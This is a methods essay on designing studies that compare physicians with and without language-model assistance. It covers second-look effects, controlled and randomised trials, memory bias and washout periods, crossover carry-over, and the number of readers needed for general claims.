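The decisions where CORA was wrong help show how many corrections could have come from a second look alone. In 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and the physician never went on to find the right one. All 110 corrections came when CORA was right. With 0 out of 44, the true rate of self-correction on such questions is probably below about 7 percent. If the same rate applied to the 171 decisions where CORA was right, a second look would account for at most about 12 of the 110 corrections.

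The rate might not generalize, though. Questions that both a physician and CORA get wrong are probably harder than average, and a wrong suggestion may have discouraged physicians from finding the right answer. Physicians might have corrected themselves more often on easier questions without a suggestion on the screen.

Of the 23 correct answers that the physician changed to wrong ones, 17 were on questions that CORA got wrong. CORA was right on the other six, so wrong advice can't explain those changes. They could be due to a slip, a misread passage or second thoughts. Counting all 23 as cases of CORA misleading the physician would therefore overstate the harm by about a third.

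A proper control would randomly assign physicians to three groups after their first answers. One group would see the question again with no help, another would get textbooks and search, and the third would see CORA's output. All three would have the same time to revise. In a hypothetical result, first answers average 70.8 percent in every group, and final answers reach 73 percent with a second look, 78 with references and 82.6 with CORA. Of the 11.8-point gain with CORA, 2.2 points would be the effect of reconsidering, 5.0 the further gain available from references, and 4.6 CORA's advantage over references, which matters most to a hospital whose doctors already have them.

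### A sequential study with a control group

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used nearly this design with an earlier version of Google's AMIE. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, with two assigned to each case. Each first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search and standard references, while the other used those resources and AMIE.

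In the search group, 37 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 12 lost it, a net gain of 25 lists or 8.3 points. In the AMIE group, 73 gained it and 11 lost it, a net gain of 62 lists or 20.5 points. A sequential study of AMIE with no comparison group would have reported a gain of 20.5 points, although clinicians without AMIE achieved two-fifths of that. The search group's gain combines the effects of search and a second look, so the second look alone probably added less than 8.3 points.

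Even with a control group, the estimated effect of AMIE depends on whether one compares final scores or gains from the first answer. The final lists contained the correct diagnosis 51.8 percent of the time with AMIE and 44.5 percent with search, a difference of 7.3 points. The gain from first to final list was 12.3 points larger with AMIE. The two estimates differ because the AMIE group started lower, at about 31 percent compared with 36 percent (calculated from the counts). Comparing only final scores ignores this difference at the start, which is a good reason to collect a first answer even in a randomised trial.

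The benefit also depends on how success is measured. Clinicians ranked the correct diagnosis first 25.2 percent of the time with AMIE and 24.3 percent with search, which is almost no difference. AMIE mostly helped clinicians include the right disease somewhere in a list of up to ten, and their lists were also longer, with a median of eight diagnoses compared with seven in the search group. That is useful if the doctor then tests for the extra diseases, but it is a weaker achievement than ranking the right one first.

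### Diagnosing hoarseness from a voice recording

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) used the sequential design with a delay. It tested whether an AI model that analyzes voices could help ear, nose and throat doctors guess the cause of hoarseness before looking at the larynx. Thirty-two clinicians, from trainees to chief physicians, each heard recordings of 25 patients and put each patient in one of seven categories, such as healthy, benign growth, or cancer and its precursors. One to two weeks later they got the same information again, with their own first answer and a card showing the model's category and reasons.

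Their accuracy rose from 49.8 to 56.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the gain of 1.7 to 13.5 points. Of the 800 pairs of answers, 355 stayed right, 99 went from wrong to right, 43 went from right to wrong, and 303 stayed wrong. Splitting the changes by whether the model was right allows a comparison with CORA.

| First answer | Model's answer | Change | CORA | Hoarseness study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
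| Wrong | Right | Corrected | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 94 of 240 (39.2%) |
| Right | Wrong | Spoiled | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 28 of 102 (27.5%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Corrected | 0 of 44 (0%) | 5 of 162 (3.1%) |
| Right | Right | Spoiled | 6 of 473 (1.3%) | 15 of 296 (5.1%) |

The clinicians in the hoarseness study took good advice less often than CORA's physicians and resisted bad advice somewhat more often. When they initially disagreed with the model, they adopted its category 39 percent of the time when it was right and 30 percent when it was wrong, so they weren't clearly telling good advice from bad. Their overall accuracy rose mainly because the model was right more often than they were. Among patients the model got wrong, the clinicians' accuracy fell from 38.6 to 29.9 percent.

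A second look can't easily explain that fall, because there is no obvious reason why reconsidering an answer would make it worse only where the model is wrong. Hou and colleagues make this argument but still call for a trial in which some clinicians review their answers without the card.

The last two rows of the table give a rough idea of how such a group might revise its answers. If clinicians without the card corrected 3.1 percent of their wrong answers (about 12) and spoiled 5.1 percent of their right ones (about 20), their accuracy would fall by one point. On this estimate, the card accounts for the whole gain. But clinicians without a card would probably correct more answers and spoil more than this, because a card that matches a clinician's answer discourages changing it.

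The delay adds another possible cause, because in one or two weeks a clinician can read about voice disorders or see similar patients. Under the stricter procedure in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians completed both rounds on the same day and could not look anything up in between. This prevented learning from outside sources, but the physicians still got a second look at all 40 cases.

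The average also doesn't show the change in how often the clinicians recognised cancer or its precursors, which might matter most to patients. They did so in 53.9 percent of the relevant assessments before seeing the card and 75.0 percent afterwards. They correctly ruled these lesions out slightly less often after seeing the card (88.1 percent, down from 90.6). Only 34 patients had such lesions, and the interval for the improvement in recognition runs from 4 to 42 percentage points, so its true size is very uncertain.

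### What randomised groups found

The trial by Goh and colleagues avoided the second-look problem by comparing separate groups of physicians, one with GPT-4 and one without. The fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without. After adjusting for differences among cases and physicians, the estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8.

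GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent. Its estimated lead over the control group was 16 points, with an interval of 2 to 30 that was wide partly because the researchers ran it only three times on each of the six cases. The result drew attention because physicians hardly improved when they had access to a model that did better alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval for the benefit to physicians rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial didn't show that GPT-4 was useless to them. It also notes that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompts or physicians dismissing correct suggestions.

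The small effect doesn't contradict CORA's 11.8 points. Physicians in Goh's control group could use Google and medical references, while CORA's physicians first answered from memory alone. CORA's answer also appeared automatically for every question, whereas Goh's physicians had to decide what to ask GPT-4 and read its replies.

Later trials have found clearer benefits. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95 percent interval 2.7 to 10.2) but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Because the trial was randomised, the improvement can be attributed to giving physicians GPT-4, but two more minutes with a textbook might have had the same effect.

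Everett and colleagues' trial provides more direct evidence against the second-look objection. In it, 43 physicians answered first and then consulted the chatbot, while 27 saw the chatbot's analysis before answering. The 27 scored 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for the other group's first answers, a difference of 9.9 points (95 percent interval 4.7 to 15.0). Both figures come from first attempts, so reconsideration can't account for the gap. After consulting the chatbot, the other group improved by 6.8 points, to 82 percent. If a second look were a large part of the benefit, that gain should have been larger than the 9.9-point difference.

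The trial also partly addresses Goh's. GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their chatbot's design, which compares its diagnoses with the physician's and critiques both. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned physicians to one chatbot or the other. The physicians in the later trial also had more experience with AI, and they had to paste in the full case, so the chatbot always had the information it needed.

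Wu and colleagues found a benefit with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Physicians scored higher with access to it than with only conventional resources, though still lower than many models working alone. The difference was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but this comparison is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use it, and the more diligent ones may have been both more likely to use it and better at the task. The main analysis avoids this problem by grouping physicians by the condition they were assigned, whether or not they used the model. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the model, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it.

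Far fewer study designs are possible with real patients, because a doctor can't treat the same illness twice, once with a model and once without. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without a language model in their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the model group and 2.0 percent in the control group, a difference that was not significant. So few treatments failed that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit, even with 9,691 patients.

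## Keeping memory of a question out of the second attempt

When physicians answer the same item in two sessions, the first attempt can affect the second. Researchers usually call this memory bias and try to prevent it with a washout, a gap long enough for physicians to forget the items. But memory bias covers three effects, and a washout protects against only two of them.

### Recognition, recall and learning

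Recognition means noticing that an item is familiar. It doesn't necessarily change the answer, since a physician may remember reading about a feverish farmer but nothing about the diagnosis.

Physicians who recall their earlier answer will often repeat it, right or wrong, which makes the two conditions look more alike than they are. Recall can also improve the second attempt. In *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, Haygood and Evans (2018) describe how Haygood, a radiologist, read the same chest X-rays twice for a colleague's experiment. On the second reading, Haygood had found two nodules in one image and was about to move on, but remembered counting three the first time and kept looking until finding the third.

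Learning means finding out the correct answer before the second attempt, either by seeing the model's output during the first session or by looking the answer up afterwards. For example, a physician might read in a model's answer that the antibiotic clarithromycin can dangerously raise the level of some statins. The physician may remember that interaction for years, even after forgetting the patient within a week.

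A washout period between attempts weakens recognition and recall because both depend on remembering a particular case. It does much less to remove what physicians learned from the first attempt, and it gives curious physicians more time to look things up. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on testing and memory, reports that a second learning session works better after a gap than immediately after the first.

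*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 26,258 family physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training) either to see some self-assessment questions again, mostly ones they had got wrong, or to see no repeats. By the end of the repetition period, physicians who had seen repeats got 58.0 percent right and the others got 43.2 percent. A year or more later, everyone answered rewritten versions of their questions. Physicians who had seen the original twice more got 60.1 percent right, those who had seen it once more got 55.7 percent, and those who had seen no repeats got 52.4 percent. The advantage was smaller by then, but it had lasted longer than any practical washout and was still present when the questions were reworded.

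### How long readers remember images

Most of the evidence on washouts comes from radiology. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments from two leading journals. In 68 of them, readers saw the same or similar images separately under each condition, so memory could have affected the results. The median gap between readings was 14 days, and the gaps ranged from one day to two years, though six experiments had none.

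In 15 of the 68 experiments (22 percent), every reader saw at least one condition in the same position, which can favour whichever condition comes second. Thirty-six (53 percent) left out at least one detail needed to judge the risk: the order of the conditions, the order of the images or the length of the gap. Haygood and colleagues found no significant change in how researchers ordered conditions or images across the experiments, which dated from 1973 to 2016.

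They recommend a gap of seven weeks, which only seven of the 68 experiments reached. This recommendation comes mainly from an experiment that Haygood and Evans describe in more detail. Twelve radiologists studied X-rays and then tried to pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. When tested immediately, they recognised 65 percent of chest X-rays and 72 percent of a more varied set of bones and joints. After an average of 50 days they recognised 50 percent, the same as guessing. In another experiment, 24 radiologists sorted old chest X-rays from new ones after one to three days and were right 67 percent of the time.

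A more recent experiment also found weak recognition after a short gap. For *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists interpreted ten chest X-rays without knowing that anyone would test their memory. At least a day later (the median was 34.9 hours), they saw X-rays of six of the same patients and six new ones. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered 50.0 percent of the repeated patients, but also 20.2 percent of the patients they had never seen. If they were equally prone to false memories of repeated patients they had forgotten, they truly recognised about 37 percent of the repeats:

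(50.0 − 20.2) / (100 − 20.2) = 37 percent.

That probably underestimates how often physicians would recognise an identical test item, because the repeated patients appeared in follow-up X-rays rather than the original images. But Fink and colleagues could include only 33 of the 76 radiologists who finished both sessions, and these 33 may have been more attentive than the others.

Pathologists seem to remember their material for longer. *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015) tested three pathologists on microscope slides, half of which they had seen before. They remembered 40 percent of the repeated slides after two weeks and 31 percent after four. Neither percentage is corrected for false memories, but the small drop suggests that waiting two more weeks doesn't help much. The College of American Pathologists nevertheless recommends a minimum wait of two weeks, according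 to *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021).

Much longer gaps appear to work. In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues had 48 pathology residents each review five new and five repeated breast biopsies after a gap of 9 to 39 months. The residents were no faster or more confident on the repeated cases and found them no easier. Each resident read so few cases that the study could have missed a small effect. Bertram and colleagues warn that a pathologist's own diagnostic standards may change during a very long washout.

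Readers may also repeat an earlier answer without knowing that they remember the case. In an experiment described by Haygood and Evans, two readers interpreted scans of patients with thyroid cancer, then read them again with extra high-resolution images. The researcher, Maria Kallergi, had planned a gap between the two readings, but the readers did the second within two days, while she was away. They insisted that they hadn't remembered the first readings. Kallergi had them repeat the second reading a month later, and the results differed significantly from both earlier sets. There were only two readers, and their standards may have shifted during the month, but their assurances were still weak evidence that memory had played no part.

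It is less clear whether recognition changes answers than whether it happens. The 24 radiologists in the experiment were, if anything, slightly less consistent on images they recognised than on those they didn't. Haygood and Evans conclude that the practical effect is unsettled.

Researchers testing AI tools have left very different gaps between the first and second attempts. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without AI. Most used a washout. The review gives the range as one week to six months, although its table includes a study with a gap of two to six hours. Four studies had no washout because readers revised their first answers immediately, as in the sequential design. Two used randomisation to avoid showing anyone the same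 data twice, and four didn't report any precaution.

### Are written cases easier to remember?

A clinical story may well be more memorable than a chest X-ray. Haygood and Evans explain that people remember things better when they can attach them to a distinctive detail or to something they already know. Haygood sometimes reported the same normal chest X-ray twice in a row without noticing, yet recognised a forearm X-ray after four years because an artery's channel through the bone was unusually wide. Written test cases are full of distinctive details, including the patient's age, job, travels and odd combination of symptoms. Test makers who choose rare diseases make their cases even more memorable.

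There is little direct evidence on how long physicians remember written cases. The closest substitute is research on people who retake professional exams and see some of the same questions. These studies measure changes in scores and mostly find that repeated questions give little advantage.

The best match for medical text is *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015), which followed 988 candidates who took the US family medicine certification exam twice in one year. The two versions shared 99 questions. Candidates changed about 15 percent of their answers to these questions from wrong to right and about 11 percent from right to wrong. Most of the net improvement also appeared on questions they hadn't seen before. The extra advantage on repeated questions was 0.029 logits (a unit of ability on the exam's statistical scale), or about 0.7 of a percentage point for someone who gets half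 the questions right.

Even with an average this small, a few people could have benefited a lot. The paper warns of a "remember-research-retest" strategy, in which candidates memorise questions, look up the answers and take the exam again. If 5 percent of candidates did this and each gained 14 points on the repeated questions, the average would rise by only 0.7 points. In a study with ten physicians, one person doing the same would raise the average by 1.4 points.

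Studies of other exams have mostly had similar results. *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* (2015) found that people who retook an identical exam improved no more than those who took a different version of equal difficulty. But *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?* found that people who took the same version twice tended to gain more, so the effect probably depends on the exam and on how people prepare.

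These exams consist mainly of short questions, which may be harder to remember than a long case. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, studied case-like tasks in an accountancy licensing exam, some of which took 20 minutes. People who retook the exam in the next quarter improved by 0.249 units of estimated ability on tasks they had seen before and by 0.200 on new ones. Those who waited three quarters improved by 0.480 and 0.387. The extra gain on repeated tasks was small, but larger after the longer wait (0.093 compared with 0.049). Tang and Schultz argue that a benefit from remembering the tasks should have faded, and credit practice and better knowledge instead. That fits the distinction between recall and learning, but people chose when to retake the exam, and those who waited may have studied differently.

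People can give the same wrong answer twice without remembering the question. Babcock and Siegel (2022), in *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance*, studied people who had let a medical imaging certificate lapse and took the exam again, typically after almost ten years. When they got a repeated question wrong both times, they chose the same wrong option 65.7 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Few can have remembered their answers for that long, so they most likely still held the same mistaken belief. If physicians repeat their answers after a two-week washout, researchers therefore can't conclude that the washout was too short.

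The exam results suggest that recognizing or recalling written questions has little effect on scores after several months. These results are weaker evidence for a study of 20 vivid cases with a two-week gap. In a typical crossover study, half the physicians also see a language model's answer to each question before their second attempt, which the exam candidates did not.

### What happens when half the readers start with the model

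*Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* tested whether doctors who examine the cervix under magnification judge it differently when they know the patient's smear result. In its balanced crossover design, one group saw the images without the smear results and then, six weeks later, with them. The other group did the reverse.

Unless the order of conditions is balanced, even a long washout can't separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the session. In *Bringing light to the reading room* (Joyce, Kassar and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read brain scans in a bright room and then, more than six months later, in a dark one. Accuracy was 97.6 percent in the bright room and 98.8 percent in the dark one. The radiologists had probably forgotten the scans, but all four read in the dark second, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the dark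 room.

Four quantities determine what a crossover study measures. Let *t* be the true benefit of the model, and *p* the session effect, which is any change between sessions that would happen with or without the model, such as getting used to the software. Let *u* be the carry-over from an unaided first session to an assisted second one, for example because physicians looked up cases that had puzzled them. Let *a* be the carry-over from an assisted first session to an unaided second one, mostly because physicians remember what the model told them.

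For physicians who answer unaided first, the assisted score comes second and includes both the session effect and the carry-over:

assisted − unaided = *t* + *p* + *u*.

For physicians who start with the model, the unaided score gets those additions, so they reduce the difference:

assisted − unaided = *t* − *p* − *a*.

The average of the two is

*t* + (*u* − *a*) / 2.

The session effect cancels out. The carry-over cancels only if it is equally large in both directions.

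Suppose physicians truly score 70 percent unaided and 80 percent with the model, so *t* is 10. The session effect is 2 points, and looking things up after an unaided session adds 1 point. To estimate *a*, suppose the model is right on 24 of the 30 questions in every 100 that physicians would miss alone. If physicians remember its answer to a quarter of those 24, they get six more questions right in a later unaided session. (If they also remember some of its wrong answers, *a* will be smaller and could even be negative.)

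| Order | First session | Second session | Assisted minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | 70 (unaided) | 83 (assisted) | 13 |
| Assisted first | 80 (assisted) | 78 (unaided) | 2 |

The average difference is 7.5 points, so the study underestimates the model's benefit by a quarter. The physician baseline is also too high. The unaided score averaged over both groups is 74 instead of 70, because half the physicians gave their unaided answers in the second session. The average therefore includes half of the 2-point session effect and half of the 6-point carry-over from the model's answers. Another model that scored 80 on its own would appear to beat the physicians by 6 points instead of 10.

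Advice from radiology therefore has to be applied carefully here. Haygood and Evans consider balancing more important than a time gap, and think it can make a gap unnecessary. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of X-ray. Neither comes with the diagnosis attached, so *u* and *a* should be similar and mostly cancel. But a language model gives physicians an answer, often with reasons, so *a* is likely to be much larger than *u*.

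Comparing the two orders doesn't separate carry-over from a session effect. Their differences of 13 and 2 are 11 points apart, which equals 2*p* + *u* + *a*. A session effect of 5.5 points with no carry-over would produce the same two differences, and the true benefit would then be 7.5. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by using only the first session, where one group scored 70 unaided and the other 80 with the model. But that turns the study into a parallel-group design, which needs far more physicians.

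### Ways to limit carry-over, and their costs

If the main aim is a physician baseline, all the physicians should answer unaided first. Haygood and colleagues warn that a fixed order can create bias, and here it can bias the estimate of the model's benefit. In the example, the physicians would gain 13 points, but three of those would come from the session effect and from looking things up. Researchers can estimate those three points with a control group that answers unaided in both sessions. If this group's score rises from 70 to 73, the other 10 points are due to the model. This design requires more physicians, half of whom never use the model.

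Another solution is to give each physician different items in the two sessions, from sets matched for specialty, format and difficulty. *Diagnostic accuracy of mammography readers and their memory performance* describes a version of this for breast X-rays, with 100 cases divided into five equally difficult sets of 20. Matching difficulty requires earlier data on each item. If the share of physicians who get an item right has a standard deviation of 25 points across items, two random sets of 20 will typically differ in average difficulty by about 8 points, a gap that could hide or mimic the whole effect of a model.

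Half the physicians answer set A unaided and set B with the model, and the other half do the reverse, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. If the model raises scores by *t* points and A is harder by *d* points, the first group's gain is *t* + *d* and the second group's is *t* − *d*, which average to *t*. This design needs twice as many questions as asking each physician the same questions twice, and researchers cannot compare a physician's unaided and aided answers to the same question.

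Matched items must test different knowledge, because rewording a question isn't enough. In *Learning Through Longitudinal Assessment*, Sandersfeld, McCarthy and colleagues studied pathologists who received an explanation after missing a question in their board's continuing assessment. On average about seven months later, the pathologists got either the same question or a "clone" with minor changes. They answered 60.6 percent of the repeats and 62.3 percent of the clones correctly, so what they had learned helped them about as much on the clones as on the repeats.

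Sandersfeld and colleagues treat these results as evidence of learning because random guessing would give 25 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the learning, since people often correct a missed question without seeing an explanation. In Babcock and Siegel's data, candidates who retook the imaging exam because they had failed it correctly answered about 43 percent of the repeated questions they had missed the first time. They had presumably studied in between, and it was a different exam, but 43 percent is a more realistic comparison than 25.

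Changing the order of the items takes almost no effort. Haygood and Evans note that people remember the first and last items in a series best, and that recognising one item can prompt memory of the next if the order is the same. A new random order for each physician and session weakens both effects and keeps tiredness from always affecting the same items. It doesn't stop learning from carrying over, because a physician who has learned the right drug dose will still know it when the question appears in a different place.

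Researchers should also withhold the answer key and the physicians' scores until both sessions are over. They can ask physicians not to look up or discuss the cases between sessions, and ask at the end whether anyone did. Physicians may resent this request if a case resembles one of their own patients, and they shouldn't ignore a gap in their knowledge that could harm someone. A shorter interval gives physicians less time to look things up, but they recognize and remember more of the cases. A longer interval also risks losing participants. In the study of smear results, 71 doctors signed up and 38 completed both surveys.

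Finally, researchers can ask after each locked answer in the second session whether the physician had seen the item before. They should include some new items to measure false recognition. At the rates Fink and colleagues found, physicians would claim to remember 50 of every 100 repeated items, but about 13 of those claims would come from false recognition and be right only by coincidence. Dropping all 50 items would waste data and could change the test's difficulty, because unusual cases are easier to remember. Reporting the scores both with and without them is better. The question also fails to detect learning, because a physician who has forgotten the patient but remembers the model's warning about clarithromycin will honestly answer that the case is new.

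## What a comparison with one physician can establish

Blinding, the order of answers and a long washout help protect the participating physicians' scores from bias. But the claim that "the model outperforms physicians" extends to physicians outside the study. How well a study supports that claim depends on how many physicians answered and how much physicians differ from one another, and a study with a single reader can't measure how much they differ.

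### Which physicians, and which items?

Suppose one physician gets 78 of 100 items right and a model gets 86. No statistical test is needed to conclude that the model beat this physician on these items. If the 100 items are a random sample from a larger pool, the result also supports a claim about the same physician on similar items. The 95 percent confidence interval around the physician's score runs from about 69 to 85. This interval reflects only the chance involved in drawing the items. It can't be read as the range in which physicians in general would score, because no other physician answered.

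*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes how radiologists classify the readers in a study. Readers are "random" if they stand for a larger group of similar readers, and "fixed" if the conclusion covers only the readers who took part. Cases are classified in the same way.

| Readers | Items | The conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | These physicians on these items |
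| Fixed | Random | These physicians on similar items |
| Random | Fixed | Similar physicians on these items |
| Random | Random | Similar physicians on similar items |

The claim "The model outperforms physicians" belongs in the last row. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a claim like this, and preferably more. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed, which can still be a useful first step. They also complain that papers too often leave out which population their conclusions cover.

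A claim about readers in general requires more data than a claim about only the readers studied. Hillis and Schartz use data from five radiologists to plan a study comparing two kinds of MRI scan for finding tears in the aorta. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, a measure of how well readers separate sick patients from healthy ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). To generalize to other radiologists, the study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. If the analysis treats the five readers as fixed, 126 patients are enough, but the result then applies only to those five radiologists.

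Comparing physicians with a model is harder still. In the MRI study, every radiologist reads both kinds of scan, so an unusually good radiologist raises both scores and the difference stays about the same. When a model answers alone, an unusually good physician raises only the physicians' score, which changes the difference.

### Why more items can't replace more physicians

The uncertainty in an average score has three sources:

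variance of the mean score = reader variance / number of readers + item variance / number of items + remainder / number of answers.

Reader variance is how much physicians differ in true performance, meaning the score each would get on an endless supply of similar items. Item variance is how much items differ in difficulty, measured by the share of physicians who would get each one right. The remainder is everything else that affects a single answer, such as a cardiologist finding a heart question easy, a lucky guess or a misread word. Psychologists split test scores the same way, into a person effect, a task effect and a residual, as *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* explains. The formula assumes that readers and items are random samples, that every reader answers the same number of items, and that every item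 gets the same number of answers.

Adding items shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, so with one reader the full reader variance remains however long the test is. Ten thousand answers from one physician would give a very precise estimate of that physician's ability, but not of the ability of physicians in general.

Few studies report how much scores vary between physicians, but the CORA experiment allows a rough estimate. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports an unaided score of 70.8 percent for 46 physicians, with a 95 percent interval of 67.0 to 74.5 calculated by resampling the physicians. The interval is 7.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points (7.5 / 3.92). Multiplying by the square root of 46 gives a standard deviation of about 13 points between individual physicians' scores.

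Most of that spread is luck, because each physician answered only 16 questions. If all 46 had exactly the same ability, their scores would still have a standard deviation of

√(0.708 × 0.292 / 16) = 0.114, or 11.4 points.

Subtracting the variances leaves the spread in true performance:

√(13.0² − 11.4²) ≈ 6 points.

To use this in the formula, we assume that item difficulty has a standard deviation of 25 points and that physicians average 70 percent. A single right-or-wrong answer then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 2,100 in squared percentage points. Readers account for 36 of that (6²) and items for 625 (25²), which leaves a remainder of 1,439. The figures below are therefore illustrative, not measured.

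| Readers | Items in the test | Items per reader | Reader term | Item term | Remainder term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 36.0 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 120 | 24 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 120 | 60 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 | 104.2 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

If a single reader scores 70 percent on 120 items, the average physician's true score could plausibly be from 56 to 84 percent. With 20 readers, the range narrows to about 64 to 76 percent. Splitting the 120 items among five physicians, 24 each, would cut the single reader's standard error by a third, probably for about the same money.

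The last row shows the opposite mistake. Fifty physicians are plenty, but six cases are a tiny sample of medicine. *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (2010) shows mathematically that averaging over more participants reduces the participant variance and the noise but not the item variance. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, many brain-imaging researchers who would never compare five people with five others still compare equally small sets of the pictures or words they show participants.

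The item term can shrink when a physician is compared with a model, because both answer the same items and a hard test usually lowers both scores. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) derives this for experiments on websites, where the estimated difference between two conditions is more precise if both use the same items equally often. Using the same items does not shrink the reader term.

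Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors on two popular language model tests could more than triple after accounting for questions that come in groups. In medicine, the questions in a group are often about the same patient. Stinard's 400 questions, for example, came from the records of only 43 patients, and someone who misunderstands one record may get several questions wrong.

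### How far to trust the 6 points

The estimate of 6 points is uncertain. With 46 physicians, the observed spread of 13 could easily have come out at 11 or 16, so the true spread between physicians could be from zero to about 12 points. The single reader's standard error on 120 items would then be from 4 to 13 points. CORA's physicians all worked in dermatology and answered dermatology questions. Physicians in a mixed group answering questions from all of medicine would probably differ more from one another.

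A study with one reader has to take its estimate of the spread between readers from another source. Calculating a spread requires at least two readers, and two give a very imprecise estimate. When the standard error is calculated from that spread, a 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the mean for two readers, such as the two attending physicians in the emergency department experiment. The multiplier falls to 3.2 for four readers and 2.4 for eight, and it approaches 1.96 only for large panels.

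A comparison with a single physician can easily misjudge whether a model is better than the average physician. Suppose the average physician would score 80 on a 120-item test and a model scores 78. With a standard error of 7.3 points, a randomly chosen physician would score below the model in about 39 percent of such studies. Those studies would report that the model had beaten "a physician", although it is slightly worse than the average one.

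The choice of reader also affects the result when researchers test whether software helps. Mallett and colleagues give results for five of their ten radiologists, picked to illustrate problems of analysis. With the polyp-marking software, one radiologist found 22 percentage points more of the patients with polyps but correctly cleared 11 points fewer of those without. Another found no more patients with polyps and correctly cleared 4 points more of those without. Researchers who tested only the first radiologist would have concluded that the software helps find polyps but causes more false alarms, while those who tested only the second would have concluded that it has almost no effect.

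A single reader's score is still useful for comparison when the gap is large. If the physician gets 40 percent and the model 90, no plausible variation between physicians would explain the gap, unless this one was badly unsuited to the test. But such variation could explain a gap of 5 or 10 points, and gaps of that size are common.

### Testing one physician against a model

When a physician and a model answer the same items, the right comparison is a paired test called McNemar's test. Items that both got right or both got wrong don't help to decide which is better, so the test uses only those that exactly one of them got right. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to have got each of these items right. The test therefore measures how surprising the observed split would be if a coin toss had decided each item.

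Take the physician with 78 right answers and the model with 86. The same totals can hide very different patterns.

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only the physician right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same mistakes | 76 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Mostly different mistakes | 66 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 0.22 |

If we count only the items that either the model or the physician got right, but not both, a ten-to-two split is fairly convincing evidence of a real difference, while a twenty-to-twelve split could well be luck. Someone who knew only the two total scores, and treated them as coming from separate sets of items, would get a p-value of about 0.14 in both cases. Researchers therefore need to publish the number of items on which the two differed, or better, every answer.

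The general version, which also works for partial credit, uses the difference between the model's score and the physician's on each item. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two models. In the example, the standard error of the 8-point lead is 3.4 points if the model's and the physician's mistakes mostly overlap and 5.6 if they don't.

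*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparisons because they can add precision without extra work. The benefit depends on both sides tending to get the same items wrong, which is likely for two similar language models but less certain for a model and a physician.

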